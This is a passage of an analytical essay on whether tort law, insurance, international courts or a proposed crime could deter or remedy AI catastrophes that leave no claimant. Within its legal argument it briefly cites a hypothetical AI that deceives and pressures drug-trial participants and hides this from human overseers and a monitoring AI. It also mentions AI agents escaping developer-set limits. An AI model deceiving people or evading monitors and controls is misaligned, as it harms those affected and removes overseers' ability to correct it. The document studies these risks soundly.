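The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is best for the developer, because the developer can lose no more than $5 billion however great the damage. If no court would survive, the developer does best by spending nothing.

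The argument is only about payment, though. The developer's managers would die too, which would give most people a strong reason to be careful. But a manager weighs his own death and perhaps his family's, not those of eight billion others. If he believes a rival will take the same gamble next month, he may also see little point in holding back.

When no one would be left to claim damages, governments lose less of a deterrent than companies do, because the threat of damages never deterred them much. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, notes that officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones, and that many governments are shielded from liability anyway. A minister who fears a public finding that the country broke the law, or an order to stop, has a reason to act even if no one would survive to collect damages.

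### Catastrophes that leave somebody to claim

The argument applies only to extinction or something very close to it. If a catastrophe destroys one state, others remain to run the courts, and the destroyed state may survive in law. In the climate proceedings, several participants said that a small island state should keep its statehood if the sea covered all its land. The Court replied in paragraph 363 of its opinion (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025) that a state does not necessarily cease to exist when one of its constituent elements disappears. Verfassungsblog points out that the Court did not name these elements. Lawyers usually list a population, a territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states.

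Suppose a pathogen designed with AI killed everyone on an island of 50,000 people. The island would lose its population and its government at once, so a remark about a state losing one element of statehood may not cover the case. If another 8,000 citizens lived abroad, they might form a government in exile and bring the claim. If they could not, other states might seek reparation in the interest of the victims' relatives, provided the obligation was owed to the international community as a whole. The respondent would face the same questions about causation as in any other case.

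Other disasters would leave plenty of claimants but cost more than the wrongdoer has. In those cases, a state is a better respondent than a company. A developer with $100 billion could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster. The United States government collects roughly $5 trillion a year and could pay that sum over a decade or two, but poorer states could not. Iraq took about three decades to pay $52.4 billion for invading Kuwait, and at that pace it would need almost 600 years to pay $1 trillion.

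Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule, under which a careful developer owes nothing, works better than strict liability when the damage could bankrupt the developer. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million for it and escapes liability, whereas the basic programme costs it $60 million. He thinks the rule also strongly encourages developers to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his own figures they wouldn't, because they would rather risk $60 million than spend $200 million for certain.

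The duty to prevent resembles a negligence rule, since a state that used due diligence owes nothing. It may therefore encourage care better than the space convention's absolute liability for disasters that a state could not fully pay for. Extinction would remove that advantage too, because no court would be left to find that a government had taken proper care.

### Charging for the near miss

Damages for a catastrophe that would leave no claimant could be collected earlier, after a smaller accident that leaves plaintiffs, a court and a solvent company. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes punitive damages for such near misses. In his example, a company puts an AI system in charge of testing a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and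 from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000.

Suppose the jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would have the company pay that sum to the participants, $20 million each, on top of the $10 million for their actual injuries. The participants have to prove that the system caused those injuries, but the $2 billion is for a catastrophe that nobody suffered, so the jury has to estimate how likely the company was to cause it.

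Weil admits that American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and dislike awards many times larger than the loss. The award here would be 200 times the loss. An international court is even less free to award punitive damages, because the International Court of Justice said in its 2022 judgment against Uganda that reparation should not be punitive. The method would have to work through national courts, or through a treaty that changed the rule.

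A punitive award also fails for extinction itself if the jury counts the full value of every life at risk. Eight billion lives at $10 million each, which is close to the figure American regulators use, come to $80 quadrillion. A 0.2 per cent chance of losing them has an expected cost of $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A developer that could pay $100 billion could cover the full award only if the chance of extinction were below about one in 800,000. Above that, the award would be as impossible to collect as compensation after an extinction.

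Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections. Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents that indicate a risk of catastrophe may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the risk case by case, with wildly different results. Developers would get such a vague signal about what to fix that they might invest in good lawyers instead. Weil replies to the third objection that every regulator has to estimate these risks somehow, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation, but juries could still reach very different estimates.

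The second objection is the most serious, and Weil largely concedes it. If developers expect no small accidents before the large one, punitive damages won't deter them. They might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of the large one. In the example, the company could train its system never to lie to trial participants without changing whatever made it willing to deceive its overseers. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil answers that the award should be large if precautions against the smaller harm would also have greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe, and small otherwise. To apply this test, courts would need to know a good deal about a kind of event that has never happened.

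Trout would instead make developers pay the government a fee before each large training run, based on the risk, in return for the government's promise to cover the damage. A run with a 0.1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster might cost $1 billion in fees. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and the survey pays extra for answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. In theory, an expert who thinks most others are honest earns most by being honest. To stop developers from understating the risk to lower their fees, the government could ignore a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

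Trout acknowledges in a footnote that a government could not pay after an existential disaster either. For extinction, then, the promise to cover the damage is worthless, and the fee is only a tax on dangerous training. The tax still avoids the no-claimant argument because the developer pays it while everyone is alive. But the size of the fee is hard to set, because the survey rewards honest answers rather than accurate ones, and nobody can check estimates of extinction against past extinctions.

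Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a narrow mandate that would push the few leading AI developers to insure their catastrophic risks with one specialised private insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the research. An insurer inspects its customers to avoid having to pay claims. It would have good reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster, but no financial reason to prevent one that would leave no policyholders.

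### Can a state break its duty before anything happens?

A government that fears a catastrophe would rather stop the dangerous conduct than win damages for it. A claim for cessation requires no proof of damage, but it does require a breach, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can breach a duty to prevent an event before the event happens.

Article 14(3) of the Articles on state responsibility supports the view that a state cannot be responsible for failing to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened. Under that rule, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. The International Court of Justice relied on the rule in paragraph 431 of its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide. It held that the duty to act arises before any genocide begins, but that a state that does nothing is not responsible if none follows. This rule would be useless against extinction,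 because the breach would begin only when humanity was already dying.

Jutta Brunnée, dean of law at the University of Toronto, takes the opposite view of the duty to prevent environmental harm. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), she argues that a breach of this duty never required a state to cause harm, and that the climate opinion has now made this clear. Two earlier judgments, on pulp mills and on a road along the San Juan River, had seemed to require harm. In her view, a state breaches the duty whenever its measures are inadequate for the risk.

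Her reading makes better sense of a duty to prevent, but it goes a little further than the Court did. She combines a phrase from paragraph 427, on states that fail to act, with one from paragraph 433, where the judges restated the general rule that responsibility does not depend on damage. Paragraph 274 of the climate opinion confirms that the duty applies before any harm. But in its 2007 judgment the Court had taken much the same view of the duty to prevent genocide, and it still required genocide to occur for a breach. In paragraph 429 of the climate opinion the judges described the wrong as conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system", and in paragraph 423 they declined to apply Article 14. Emissions had already done significant harm, so the Court did not have to decide whether a state can breach the duty before any harm occurs.

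The best argument for Brunnée's view is that due diligence is a standard of conduct, like a speed limit, which a driver breaks whether or not he hits anyone. Article 14(3) fits an obligation to prevent a particular event, such as an attack on an embassy, better than an obligation to supervise an industry properly. The 2007 judges' reservation about other duties to prevent helps her less, because they took the rule on timing from the general law, and a respondent in an AI case will cite that rule.

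One way a claimant can avoid the dispute over causation is to complain that the respondent failed to assess the risk, since a state can breach that duty before any accident. In the San Juan River case, the Court held in 2015 that Costa Rica should have carried out an environmental impact assessment before building its road, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm. The Court granted Nicaragua a declaration but no compensation.

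The claimant can also start from harm that has already happened. Paragraph 274 covers cases where more harm may follow. If AI agents have already entered a state's hospitals or ministries, that state can complain of a breach that has produced an event, and ask for an order that reduces the danger of a much worse one. Like Weil's punitive damages, this approach depends on a smaller accident happening first.

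### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

People have already asked courts to prevent the end of the world. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was due to start its Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Some critics feared the collider's particle collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN's safety reviews found no danger, partly because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the planets and stars they hit.

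In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop CERN's Large Hadron Collider until American agencies had reviewed its environmental effects. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and did not run the machine. The district judge dismissed the case in 2008 because the review law applied only to major federal projects, and so small a contribution did not make the collider one. In 2010 the appeals court held that a speculative fear of harm gave the plaintiffs no right to sue. It also found that the American government was only an observer on CERN's council and could not control the laboratory. Therefore, even if the collider had destroyed the Earth, the missing review would not have been the cause, and a court order for a review would not have prevented the destruction.

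Germany was a much better target, since it was a full member of CERN and its largest funder. A German citizen asked the Federal Constitutional Court to make the government act against the experiments, but in February 2010 the judges refused to take up her complaint. They held that general distrust of physics was not enough, and that she had to explain coherently how the experiments might cause the damage. She had to do this however great the feared damage, even if it was the destruction of the Earth, because otherwise anyone could stop any project by imagining a terrible enough result.

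The two cases failed for different reasons. The American plaintiffs sued a government that could not have removed the danger. The German complainant sued a government with some influence over CERN but could not show that the danger existed.

No court examined the physics. The law professor Eric Johnson argued in a 2009 article, *The Black Hole Case*, that courts could still review such a case properly. Judges can't check the equations, and almost every expert who can has a professional interest in the experiment. Weighing costs against benefits doesn't help much, because even a minute chance of losing everything outweighs any benefit. Johnson suggested that judges look instead for signs of unreliability that an outsider can recognise, such as reviewers who weren't independent or a safety argument that had changed over time. The argument for particle colliders had changed. Physicists first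 said that no such machine had enough energy to make a black hole. After new theories suggested that the Large Hadron Collider might make one, they said that any black hole would evaporate at once, and later they added evidence from dense stars that had survived cosmic rays.

An argument can still be correct after it has been changed, and the changes probably improved this one. But the reliability of a safety argument can matter more than its risk estimate. Suppose the reported risk of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that the report is badly wrong and the risk is actually one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

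Johnson's approach suits AI well. A judge who cannot follow the details of how a model works can still ask who tested it, who paid the testers, and whether the developer's earlier assurances held up. A claimant would also have evidence that the collider's critics lacked, because AI agents have repeatedly broken out of the limits their developers set. These escapes show only that the early steps towards a loss of control are possible, and a court that followed the German judges would want a coherent account of the later steps too.

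### Proving causation about the future

A claimant that wants an order before any catastrophe has to prove that the respondent's conduct raises the risk and that the order would lower it. This requires comparing the future with the order to the future without it. The claimant doesn't need to identify the model that did the damage or show that nobody's later decision broke the chain of causation.

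Suppose experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 2 per cent if nothing changes, and leading developers work in states A, B and C. A court orders A to impose strict testing and pauses. Developers in B and C carry on, and perhaps speed up, so the risk falls only to 1.8 per cent. If all three states imposed the same rules, it would fall to 0.5 per cent. State A will argue that the order is almost pointless, which applies the replacement defence to future harm.

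The claimant can answer that even a small reduction in risk matters when the stakes are this high. If the catastrophe is extinction, cutting the risk by 0.2 percentage points saves 16 million lives on average (0.002 × 8 billion). This answer fails if the order increases the risk. If A's developers are the most careful of the three, a pause might put a reckless rival in the lead and raise the risk to 2.2 per cent. The claimant would therefore do well to ask for containment or monitoring rules, which reduce the danger from A's developers without slowing them much.

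It could also ask for cooperation. In paragraph 277 of the climate opinion, the judges said that states need to coordinate to avert the shared risk, and treated cooperation as a legal duty. An order that A negotiate in good faith with B and C would aim at the larger reduction, to 0.5 per cent, but would achieve nothing if B and C refused.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands brought similar cases at the International Court of Justice against nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and in 2016 it dismissed those three cases because the Marshall Islands had not shown that a legal dispute existed when it filed them. A state worried about AI should therefore send the respondent a clear written protest before it sues.

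A case at the International Court of Justice takes years, so the claimant would probably also seek a temporary order. For that it must show a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to the rights it is claiming. Australia and New Zealand obtained temporary orders against French nuclear tests in 1973, when more tests were plainly coming. In 2006 the Court refused Argentina's request to halt the building of pulp mills in Uruguay, because Argentina could not show that construction posed an imminent threat. Extinction would be irreparable, but a claimant might struggle to show that it was imminent. Its case would be stronger if a developer had announced a date for releasing a model that had already escaped its controls in tests.

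### A duty to regulate for extinction

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause extinction. Under the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a grave danger. They combine this with the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. On this reasoning, a government that leaves the risk unregulated is already breaking the law.

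They concede that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. A claimant may not need to settle that debate, because the 2025 opinion treats precaution as part of due diligence. Under paragraph 275, the required care also increases with both the probability and the seriousness of the possible harm. A claimant could use these passages to argue that even a small risk of extinction requires a lot of care, although the Court was writing about the environment.

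The right to life has a narrower reach, because human rights treaties mostly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. China has not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States denies that the treaty binds it abroad. These limits matter less for extinction than for a cyberattack on a foreign hospital, because each government owes protection to its own people, who would die with everyone else. But a foreign state would still have no obvious court to complain to.

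It is harder to determine what the duty requires. Druzin and colleagues wrote that existing rules did not address extinction. Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York have since required frontier developers to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic behaviour by their models. The United States could cite these laws to show that it regulates the risk. The claimant would then have to show that the laws reduce the risk too little and that another measure would reduce it more.

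The precautionary principle may also support opposite courses of action. Cass Sunstein, a critic of the principle, argues that regulation creates risks of its own, so a rule against taking risks can forbid both acting and not acting. For example, a pause in AI development might delay better defences against pandemics. The objection works against a general appeal to precaution, but less well against a specific order, such as keeping untested agents off the internet, that would do little harm if the fears proved groundless.

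### A crime of endangering humanity

*Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017) proposes making it an international crime to expose humanity to a serious danger of near extinction. The offence, postericide, would cover "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". It would apply to individuals, such as political leaders and company executives, rather than to states. A court could try them before any catastrophe occurred, so prosecution would not depend on anyone surviving it.

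She compares the crime to drunk driving. A prosecutor does not have to show that a drunk driver was likely to kill someone on a particular trip, only that he drove with more alcohol in his blood than the law allows, because lawmakers know that this type of conduct is dangerous. For postericide, the dangerous conduct would be creating or worsening an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued.

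The comparison also shows the main weakness of her proposal. Lawmakers set the alcohol limit using records of how often drivers with different blood alcohol levels kill people, but no such records exist for extinction. McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who says we should set aside questions of exact probability if the possible loss is massive, prevention does not cost too much, and we understand how the loss would happen and can see the conditions for it building up. Climate change fits this test fairly well. But McKinnon places AI among the technological dangers for which there is much less evidence and reliable theory, so a defendant could argue that training a powerful model does not yet meet the third condition. Someone would therefore still have to prove what this type of act can cause, even though the prosecutor would not have to prove what the defendant's particular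 act would have caused.

McKinnon finds no precedent in international criminal law for an offence of endangerment, and says that existing offences require intention. States would have to agree to add it, and neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court. She worries that trying to add it might weaken an already fragile system.

Her other doubt is that people would go to great lengths to hide their activities, which could increase the danger. Ramakrishnan sees the same problem in ordinary lawsuits, which discourage developers from investigating risks because the results could become evidence against them. The threat of prison would make this worse. On McKinnon's account, a reckless person is aware of the danger and ignores it, so an executive who never orders the tests has a possible defence. A government that does not investigate has a weaker defence, because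 the Court said in paragraph 283 of the climate opinion that due diligence requires states to seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk, as far as their means allow.
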